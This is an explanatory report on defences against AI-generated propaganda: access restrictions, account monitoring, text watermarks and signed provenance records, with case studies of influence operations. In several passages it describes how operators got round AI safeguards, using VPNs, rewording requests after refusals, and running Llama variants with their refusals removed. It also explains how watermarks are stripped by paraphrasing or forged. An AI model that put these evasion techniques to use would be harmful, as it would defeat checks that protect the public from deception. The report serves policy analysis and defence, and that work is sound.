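# Watermarks, provenance records and access limits as defences against AI propaganda

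## Restricting access to AI models as a defence against propaganda

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. Governments run such operations, and so do private firms with paying clients. Much of what they produce is text, such as social media posts, replies, and articles for websites that pose as local newspapers. People used to write nearly all of this text, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write it for them.

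AI developers can respond to propaganda in two broad ways. They can try to keep propagandists away from their models by restricting access, or they can leave the models open and help platforms and readers recognise the output as AI-generated. Access restriction covers any limit a developer puts on who may use a model or for what, from withholding the model to monitoring and banning accounts.

### What a language model adds

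*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) groups the changes that language models are likely to bring under actors, behaviour and content. Cheaper text lets people run operations they could not afford before, and gives an advantage to propaganda-for-hire firms that automate. It also makes large campaigns easier to run and allows tactics that once cost too much, such as using a chatbot to persuade people one at a time. Models can also write fluently in languages that the propagandist barely knows.

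Investigators have often found fake accounts because many of them pasted the same paragraph. An AI model can word one message in a thousand different ways, which removes that clue.

Cheaper and more varied text does not necessarily change more minds. Josh Goldstein, the study's lead author, warned against "threat inflation" in CyberScoop's *Researchers* (2023). The article also cited a study of Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election, which found no meaningful relationship between seeing the campaign's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

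### Four places to intervene

According to Goldstein and colleagues, propaganda written with a language model works only if a capable model exists, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and those people believe it. Defenders can intervene at any of these four stages.

1. *Model construction.* Developers can build models that stick more closely to facts, or seed the training data with traceable material so that the output is detectable later. Governments can control the hardware.
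2. *Model access.* Developers can tighten usage rules and agree norms about which models to release. Access restriction belongs here.
3. *Dissemination.* Platforms and developers can work together to spot AI text. Text watermarks (statistical patterns in a model's word choices) do their work at this point, although the developer has to plant them earlier. So do provenance records, which are signed statements of where a file came from.
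4. *Belief formation.* Schools and other institutions can teach media literacy, and labels can tell readers that a machine made what they are reading.

Restricting access to AI models is the only defence now debated by AI developers and regulators that is meant to prevent propaganda text from being generated. Watermarks, provenance records and labels are meant to inform people about text that has already been generated.

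### How developers restrict access

The most direct way to restrict access is to withhold the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Staged release allows time for study and preparation, but it offers no protection once the full model is out, because anyone can then download it and run it unobserved.

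OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its own servers. Users send in requests and get text back. Early users also had to describe what they wanted the model for, but OpenAI dropped this requirement after about eighteen months, according to *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). Keeping the weights closed makes the other controls possible because every request passes through the company's servers.

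The company first writes usage rules, and may refuse service to whole countries, as OpenAI does with Russia. It then trains the model to refuse requests that break the rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The company also uses automated systems and spot checks to look for signs of propaganda work in the requests the model accepts. When these checks find signs, or an outside group sends a tip, investigators trace the connected accounts and the company bans them. It can then build detectors based on the operation's habits and share domain names and account handles with other companies.

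### What the developers caught

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish reports on the operations they shut down. Many of the reports rate each operation's reach on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays on one platform, to Category Six, for an operation that provokes a policy response or calls for violence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI reported on smaller batches as it went. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) dealt with two clusters of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. The cases differ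 a good deal in size and in what the operators wanted from the model:

| Operation | What the model did | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute" (OpenAI) | Wrote social media posts promoting the institute's website | Low Category Three |
| Russian "Dark Clark" operation in Latin America (OpenAI) | Mostly wrote internal reports; also fake leaked documents | Category Five |
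| Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Wrote scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged government papers | Category Four |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category Two |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts; rewrote news | Category Two |

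Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions had channels that AI did not supply. The Central African operation had an FM station, and staff at Russian state media who used Claude as a sub-editor could publish the results through Sputnik and RT. Dark Clark ran a research centre with real employees in Latin America. OpenAI placed it higher on the scale than any operation it had previously disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what the centre published was their own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Banning such an operation takes away a writing tool but leaves its radio station or employees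 in place.

The companies choose which cases to publish, rate each operation's audience themselves, and cannot report operations they missed. Their reports are good evidence that monitoring catches real propagandists, but readers cannot tell from them what share it catches.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Whether bans deter anyone depends partly on cost. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimated the cost of producing short posts by hand, with a monitored commercial model, and with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

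The inputs come largely from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll farms". Writers there earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and turned out 5 to 25 posts in that time, so that a hand-written post cost 44 cents on average. With a model, the worker reviews drafts instead of writing them. Musser assumed that reviewing goes two to ten times as fast as writing, and that running the model costs at most 2.4 cents a post. A usable post then costs

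(*w* / *αL* + *c*) / *p*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* the speed-up from reviewing, *c* the cost of running the model and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. The model pays for itself when this comes to less than *w* / *L*, the cost of writing by hand. Because *c* is small, the test is roughly whether *α* exceeds 1/*p*. If a worker can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, one good draft in four is enough.

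Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random draws of the inputs and found that the propagandist breaks even, on average, when 25% of drafts are usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If 75% are usable, the cost of a post falls from 44 cents to about 13 cents with average inputs. Over ten million posts, the propagandist saves about $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is realistic for a state, since Musser estimates from Twitter's takedown data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded it.

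Monitoring adds a small expected cost to every draft, equal to the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught. Musser estimated the cost of a ban as the half hour to two hours of a worker's time needed to set up a new account, or $6.84 on average. Monitoring can work if the only alternative is to write by hand. A developer who caught 4% of drafts would eliminate the whole advantage of a model with 75% usable output, while a detection rate below 0.1% would have almost no effect.

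An open-weight alternative changes the result. The propagandist now puts up with monitoring only while the commercial model's better quality is worth the trouble, and otherwise switches. Suppose the open model performs 90% as well. Once the developer catches about 0.2% of drafts, the propagandist does better to leave, and stricter monitoring imposes no further cost. Over ten million posts the most that monitoring can add is under $250,000, less than a tenth of the saving. (Musser elsewhere gives $740,000 for a similar pair of models, but average inputs in the paper's own formula yield nearer $100,000, so the lower estimate looks safer.)

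The calculation leaves out distribution, which may cost more than the writing, and it relies on limited, mostly Russian wage data. It also assumes that propagandists weigh costs carefully. Musser doubts that they do, and notes that Russian operations were slow to adopt deepfakes that had been technically available for years. Propagandists who find ChatGPT convenient may keep using it even when a cheaper option exists.

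### CopyCop and the models outside anyone's control

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of their 2023 study, that propagandists would move towards open models even if developers kept the best ones private. The Russian network CopyCop appears to have done so. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future counted more than 300 websites that the network set up in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets.

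Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, judges it very likely that CopyCop generates its articles on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to pay for. It probably uses two variants of Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta had published. Other people had altered these variants to remove the model's refusals. The evidence is circumstantial but comes from several sources. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained at a Moscow round table in January 2025 that Western models were no good for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. A French television interview showed a script of his that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Investigators also found the login page of a self-hosted chat interface on a domain linked to him.

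None of the developer's controls work when someone downloads a Meta model and runs it independently. Meta cannot see the prompts, close an account or recall the files.

Running models locally had a drawback for CopyCop. Its articles kept appearing with stray chatbot remarks, such as a closing note that the rewrite "aims to provide a clear and concise summary of the original text". Recorded Future attributes this to the altered models, which follow instructions less reliably once their refusals have been removed. The pressure on commercial services may therefore have pushed the network towards less reliable models, whose mistakes helped to expose it. This benefit is limited because it lasts only while open models remain unreliable, and the stray remarks did not stop CopyCop from expanding into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

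CopyCop's effectiveness probably came from its targeted fakes rather than its mass-produced articles. Recorded Future (2024) had already judged the articles unlikely to have as much impact. CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, and the ones that spread tend to be deepfakes and staged whistleblower interviews shared by sympathetic influencers. The AI-written articles mainly make the websites look active.

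Operators who do use commercial services have also stopped depending on a single one, so a ban by one company still leaves them with others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese operator that also used more than one model.

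### What a company learns from the propagandists it lets in

Defenders of restriction can reply that propagandists still use monitored services and reveal a lot about their operations there. OpenAI began its August 2026 investigation with some AI-written posts and uncovered a fake institute, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from other people's work. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT to write up their activities for their bosses, and that these write-ups revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their own security precautions.

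This is probably the best argument for monitoring, and better than the argument from cost. But it is in tension with the aim of keeping propagandists out, because OpenAI would have learned nothing about these users if it had shut them out completely. The intelligence it gained by watching them therefore supports monitored access, but does little to support withholding a model.

### Four questions for any defence

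Every defence against AI propaganda can be judged by whether it covers models that propagandists run themselves, whether it withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it, whether it acts before or after publication, and how much it burdens lawful users.

Access restrictions do not reach far enough, because a developer that withholds its next model's weights cannot stop other developers from publishing theirs or recall copies already downloaded. The availability of open-weight models matters all the more because few propagandists would build their own. Musser estimated that if a propagandist could adapt an open model for $600, a $4.6 million training run would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts.

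Determined opponents can get round access restrictions with some effort. Both of the Russian groups that OpenAI banned in August and October 2026 used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get past the block on their country. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, they negotiated milder wording and carried on. Refusals can still matter in the worst cases. The Central African operation wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

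The main advantage of restricting access, at least in principle, is timing, since a refusal stops the text before anyone can publish it. Bans come later, but Anthropic stresses that it may catch an operation while the operators are still setting it up. It did stop the French agency before the fake sites had found a real audience. But those sites showed signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic disrupted the operation in December at the earliest, when thousands of articles were already online.

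The harm to lawful users is harder to measure, because the restrictions affect everyone who uses the service. A country block shuts out dissidents along with state employees. Monitoring requires a company to inspect its customers' conversations. Content rules also block innocent users, because much of what propagandists ask for is ordinary work. The Russian state-media staff wanted translations, headlines and screen captions, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop honest newsrooms. Anthropic could ban them only by finding out who they were and where the text went. A critic quoted in September 2026 by WDBO, a Florida radio station, objected to "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The objection is stronger if most influence operations persuade hardly anyone, since the restrictions then burden many people to prevent little harm. For people who take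 that view, it makes more sense to leave the models open and mark their output, provided the marks stay intact.

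## Text watermarks: how they work and how easily they are lost

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a classifier, a program that guesses from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI took the classifier offline that July, and The Decoder (2024), a news site, called it unreliable.

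Later classifiers may do better, but developers train language models to write like humans. As Fairoze, Garg and Jha argue, any classifier that relies on style alone should therefore make more mistakes as the models improve. A text watermark provides a more definite signal, because the developer embeds it while the model writes and a detector with the right key can test for it later.

### Green and red tokens

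A language model writes in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed to intervene just before the draw:

1. A program combines the preceding token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
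2. It uses that number to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A different preceding token gives different lists.
3. It adds a small fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then draws as usual.

When several words fit equally well, the bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green one. If only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus is too small to stop the model from choosing it, even if it isn't green.

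Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model. The detector then computes

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the number of tokens tested and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about *γT* green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* measures how far the text lies above what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* exceeds 4, which happens to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

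With half the vocabulary green (*γ* = 0.5), the formula gives these scores:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited passage | 200 | 130 | 4.24 |
| Same passage after half its positions lose the signal | 200 | 115 | 2.12 |
| One short post, also 65% green | 50 | 32.5 (average) | 2.12 |
| Four such posts from one account, pooled | 200 | 130 | 4.24 |

About one unmarked text in 60 reaches a score of 2.12 by chance, so neither the edited passage nor the single post is much evidence of a watermark. The four posts together are strong evidence, provided one marked model wrote all of them.

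In their own experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each. The passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, often because the model had memorised them from its training data.

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

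The green bonus raises the probability of some words, which can lower the quality of the writing. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use are designed to avoid this by keeping each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, the same as in the original model.

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini chatbot. The system draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament, as The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) explains. The key and the preceding words decide each round. The detector recomputes the results from the key and checks whether the words in the text won their rounds more often than would be expected by chance. Google compared users' ratings across roughly 20 million Gemini responses and found no measurable loss of quality.

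The watermark signal is strongest when the key determines every choice the model makes, but the model then gives the same answer every time the context is the same. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the randomness in the model's choices the key can determine. Li Xiang, the system's first author, described to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a model that is equally likely to end a sentence about the weather with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so both words remain possible under any key and the average across keys stays at 50%.

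This restraint may make the mark harder to find in edited text. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee modelled a text of *n* tokens in which editing leaves the mark on a share *n*^−*p* of positions, while the model's uncertainty about its next word shrinks as *n*^−*q*. They proved that in very long texts a detector can find textGrain's mark only if *p* + *q* < 1/2. For an older design, in which the key determines every choice, the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1. If *q* is 0.4, the older mark is detectable for *p* below 0.3, and textGrain's only for *p* below 0.1. They trace the difference to a detail of textGrain's construction, and show that another scheme could preserve as much freedom without making the mark harder to detect.

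The two commercial systems, SynthID-Text and textGrain, perform about equally well on ordinary unedited text. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested them on 200-token answers from an open model, allowing one false positive in 1,000, and both had a detection rate of 89%. They then turned on speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, although textGrain's own method for this case kept it at 84% with a slightly smaller speed-up. Sander and colleagues work at Meta, and their own watermark had the highest detection rate, at 89%. Their result still suggests that a watermark may be weaker in a fast commercial service than in the laboratory.

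### From a shelved project to the 2026 rollouts

OpenAI had a working watermark years before it used one. It grew out of work by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at the company. By August 2024 it had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI said that the watermark held up well against local changes, but that translation or rewriting by another model could defeat it, which made evasion "trivial". The company also worried that readers might hold the watermark against people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

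OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to watermark ChatGPT's text. In a survey it commissioned in 2023, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage and achieved little, because a determined cheat could choose a model that left no mark.

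EU rules that took effect in August 2026 require every provider in the European market to mark its output. Anthropic explained its plans on 14 August in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The company uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Models released on or after 2 August carry the mark from launch. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an outside audit, reported that Anthropic had not yet extended it to Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5 by 23 September. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since covered these and other models, including some as old as Opus 3. It warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models when a customer changes certain settings.

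OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI planned to start marking text for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, over the following weeks. The mark is off by default for customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but they can switch it on anywhere in the world.

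Neither company lets the public use its detector. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to businesses that must check their own Claude output. Neither company names social media platforms among its examples, although platforms are best able to gather a suspicious account's posts.

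### How much editing the mark survives

OpenAI published test results for the textGrain watermark, using a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. On psychology topics, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially worse on mathematical text, which leaves the model less choice of words. Other designs have the same weakness. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarks on seven tasks and found that they had trouble performing consistently across more and less predictable text.

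Editing the text reduced detection far more than shortening it did. In a separate test on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

Small edits can do so much harm because each token choice depends on the tokens before it. If a watermark depends on the previous three tokens, a position keeps its signal only if its own token and those three all survive. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about two thirds of positions intact (0.9⁴), and replacing a quarter leaves fewer than a third (0.75⁴). A watermark that depends on only one previous token survives editing better, but an outsider can more easily work out its pattern by studying the output.

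### False flags among a million passages

The effect of a 1% false positive rate depends on how rare marked text is. Suppose a platform checks a million passages of about 200 tokens, and 1% of them, or 10,000, carry the mark. If the detector catches 80% of the marked passages, it flags 8,000 correctly. It also flags 1% of the other 990,000, so 9,900 of its 17,900 flags, more than half, are false alarms.

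Editing lowers the share of flags that are correct, because it reduces correct flags but not false ones. At the 17% detection rate OpenAI measured on heavily edited text, the platform would have 1,700 correct flags and the same 9,900 false ones.

A stricter threshold helps a lot. If the platform accepted only one false positive in 1,000 and still caught 89%, as in Meta's test on unedited answers, it would make 8,900 correct flags and 990 false ones. Pooling an account's posts makes a strict threshold easier to reach. But even a correct flag shows only that a particular company's model produced some of the words, and most people who use these models are not propagandists.

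### Can anyone keep a mark in place?

*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) makes the sceptics' case. A person can have a second model, one that doesn't watermark its output, rewrite the text, and the new wording will carry little or none of the first model's pattern. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its mark, though it questions whether the result still counts as Claude's text. The cost is unlikely to deter a propagandist, since on Musser's figures a second run through a model would use up only a small part of the money AI saves.

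Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that any watermark which leaves the text's quality intact can be removed by an attacker who can judge whether a text is good and alter it without making it worse. The proof does not show that removal is always easy. An attacker with a good enough unmarked model could also use that instead, so the result matters most where the marked model writes better than anything else the attacker can use.

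Defenders of watermarks cite evidence from long texts. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite marked passages. The detector scored a randomly chosen rewritten passage above a randomly chosen unmarked one more than 85% of the time at 200 tokens and more than 90% of the time at 600, where guessing would give 50%. Volunteers who tried to remove the mark by hand weakened it more, but the detector could usually still find it after about 800 tokens, even at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Rewriters tend to reuse phrases from the original, so evidence of the mark accumulates as the text gets longer. Since *z* grows with the square root of length, a text that has lost half its signal needs four times as many tokens to reach the same score.

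These results warrant some caution because they concern the green-list watermark, with a strong bonus and lists that depend on a single preceding token, and because today's models can rephrase text more thoroughly than GPT-3.5 could. A score that ranks marked texts higher 85% of the time is far too weak to justify an accusation on its own. OpenAI's editing results are a better guide to what a current commercial watermark can withstand.

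Watermarks can still be useful because many operators will not bother to remove them. Li told 樊 that textGrain is useful mainly against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged. Propagandists often do this. CopyCop left its chatbot's stray remarks in its articles, and the French agency published thousands of articles, which left little time for careful editing. If Claude's output had carried its watermark then, investigators with the detector could have pooled hundreds of long articles from each site to test for it. The watermark would not have exposed CopyCop, because CopyCop ran its own models.

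### Forged marks and the dispute over public detectors

An attacker can also forge a watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) describes attacks that make a text falsely appear to come from a marked model, sometimes after the attacker has inferred the pattern from the model's output. A propagandist could use a forged mark to discredit a genuine document, such as a leak, by making it look as if a chatbot wrote it. The danger grows as courts, newsrooms or platforms put more trust in the detector.

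This is one reason companies keep their detectors private. With unlimited access, an attacker could keep altering a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and Li argues that an open detector would effectively be a tool for laundering text. Critics answer that a private detector concentrates power in the company that runs it. The Next Web reported before the private preview began that the investor Bill Gurley objected that Anthropic would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if it alone could read the mark. Outside checks are also difficult. *Watermark Claims Under Test* notes that its researchers did not qualify for the preview, and that Anthropic does not disclose how many keys it uses or when it skips marking.

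A watermark with two keys may offer a compromise. The company publishes one key so that anyone can run a basic test, and keeps the other secret for a fuller check. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) found that a private test using both keys caught most forgeries that had passed the public one, and that attackers with access to the public detector were only slightly better at removing marks than those without it. Meta's TextSeal2 can be set up the same way, although its public test is weaker than the full one. If these results hold for commercial systems, the case for complete secrecy is weaker than the companies suggest.

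### Text watermarks against influence operations

Propagandists can avoid text watermarks by running an open-weight model themselves, because the mark is added by the program that picks the tokens, and whoever runs the model can change that program to leave the mark out. They can also get unmarked text from some commercial services. Claude's text is watermarked worldwide, but ChatGPT's is unmarked by default for users outside the EU. Each detector recognises only its own company's mark, so an investigator may have to consult several.

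A text watermark is a weak defence against a determined opponent, but it can be a strong one against someone careless, especially when investigators can collect long articles or many posts from the same source.

A watermark can be detected only after the text has been written, whereas a refusal prevents the text from being written at all. A platform could in principle test posts before they appear, but it would need access to the detectors and would have to accept false alarms. Watermarks are most useful to outsiders who see only the published text, and least useful to the AI company, which can already inspect the conversations on its own servers.

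Watermarks cost lawful users little money and do little harm to the quality of the text. Anthropic found no effect on Claude's writing, and neither company's mark identifies the user. The larger problem is that a watermark can bring lawful users under suspicion. If someone asks Claude to correct a few commas, the text will probably carry no detectable watermark, because nearly all the words remain the writer's own. But if a campaigner writes an article in her own language and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the detector cannot distinguish her article from one that Claude invented.

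## Signed records and watermarks for images, audio and video

The CopyCop stories that spread tended to be deepfakes and staged interviews, so marks on pictures, sound and video may matter more against propaganda than marks on text. Developers can attach a signed provenance record to these files and can also hide a watermark in the pixels or the sound.

The main standard for signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Apps show the records to users under the name Content Credentials.

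### How a C2PA record works

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street.

1. OpenAI's software writes statements about the file, for example that an OpenAI tool made it with generative AI.
2. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the statements. The hash ties the record to this one file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate, a digital document in which a recognised issuer confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI.
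4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list.

If someone alters the picture, it no longer matches the hash, and changing the statements invalidates the signature. An outsider without the key cannot sign a false record in OpenAI's name, but anyone can delete the real record.

OpenAI has attached these records to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, because uploads, resizing and screenshots often destroy the record, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. The picture of the street might then fare as follows:

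| What happens to the picture | Signed record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT generates it | Attached and valid | Present |
| Someone crops it in Photoshop | Photoshop can sign a new record and keep the old one as history | Normally survives |
| Someone posts it on a social network | Usually missing from the copy that others see | Normally survives |
| A reader takes a screenshot | Gone, because the screenshot is a new file | Normally survives |

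An editing program that does not support the standard either drops the record or leaves one whose hash no longer matches. The record can also be lost when a user saves the file. The Decoder found that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved with a right-click and "Save as".

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements in it and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not prove that the scene is real or the caption true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that viewers still have to decide whether they trust the signer.

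An accurate record can even help a propagandist. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes one of the study's scenarios, in which an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo. The new record correctly lists the use of AI, and the attacker can cite it as grounds for dismissing the whole photo.

The Microsoft team modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that let software match a file against a database of known ones). Only 20 gave a high-confidence result, The Decoder reports. Each of those needed a valid signed record, either attached to the file or stored elsewhere and found through a watermark. By that standard, a watermark with no record behind it can help an investigator but is too weak to present to the public as a conclusion. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has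 a stake in signed records, but its reasoning is sound because a watermark alone carries much less information about what happened to the file than a signed record does.

### Certifying real footage

Marks on AI output don't help against propagandists whose tools don't add them. Signing real footage avoids this problem because the photographer or newsroom adds the signature. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon can attach C2PA records. If a news agency signs its video of a protest, viewers can check whether a copy matches the original, and the agency has evidence to offer anyone who calls the original a deepfake.

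Signing genuine footage helps more than marking AI output when propagandists leave their fakes unmarked, but it protects only signed footage. Most genuine footage is unsigned, so viewers who treated every unsigned clip as fake would wrongly dismiss a great deal of real material, including video from witnesses with older phones.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the device that produces it. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to protect the signing process inside secure hardware. Even then, if CopyCop filmed one of its staged whistleblower interviews with a secure camera, the video would have a valid record.

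### How SynthID marks pixels and sound

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks that SynthID uses for images. An encoder adds a pattern to the finished picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. A decoder later scores how strongly a picture shows that pattern. A screenshot discards the file's signed record but keeps the watermark, because it copies the pixels. Compression and cropping damage the pattern, but the decoder can usually still recognise it.

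The decoder can also read a short hidden message that identifies the service that made the image. The version that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel image, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). In audio, SynthID alters the sound wave. It marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so a detector may find a mark in the soundtrack but not in the frames. Google leaves some images unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because the changes would be visible.

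In Google's own tests, researchers put marked images through 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, cropping and added noise, and set the decoder to wrongly flag one unmarked image in 1,000. The partner version detected 99.72% of the marked images under the worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best system. It detected 98.06% when several alterations were combined at full strength. These alterations imitate everyday handling. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security against people who set out to remove or forge the mark is impossible, and they aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

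### What outsiders have found

There is less independent evidence, but most of it suggests that SynthID survives ordinary sharing and fails against skilled attackers. In July 2026 a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark was still there after people had screenshotted and reposted the picture across several platforms. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the visible marks from five Google-made images, but Google's chatbot Gemini still recognised all five.

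The results for deliberate removal are much worse. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and found that it withstood one kind of attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few for a precise failure rate, but enough to show that an expert can defeat the mark. Detection can also fail after changes that take no expertise. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-made image that someone had photographed on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector, which looks for a different watermark, missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

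False alarms have come partly from the chatbot that relayed the results. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about a doctored photo that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported a SynthID mark, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini appeared to mix up results within a single chat, and that it consistently gave false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

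Some cases cannot be attributed to the chatbot. In October the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. False flags are hard to avoid entirely at the scale Google reports, which is a million verification requests a day. At the error rate in its published tests, a million unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false flags.

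### The public detectors of 2026

Text watermark detectors remain private, but the public can now use several detectors for other media. OpenAI opened one for images in May 2026. On 31 July it began adding SynthID watermarks to audio and extended the detector to audio files. The audio has no C2PA record, according to OpenAI's help page. The detector detects only OpenAI's own marks and does not accept video.

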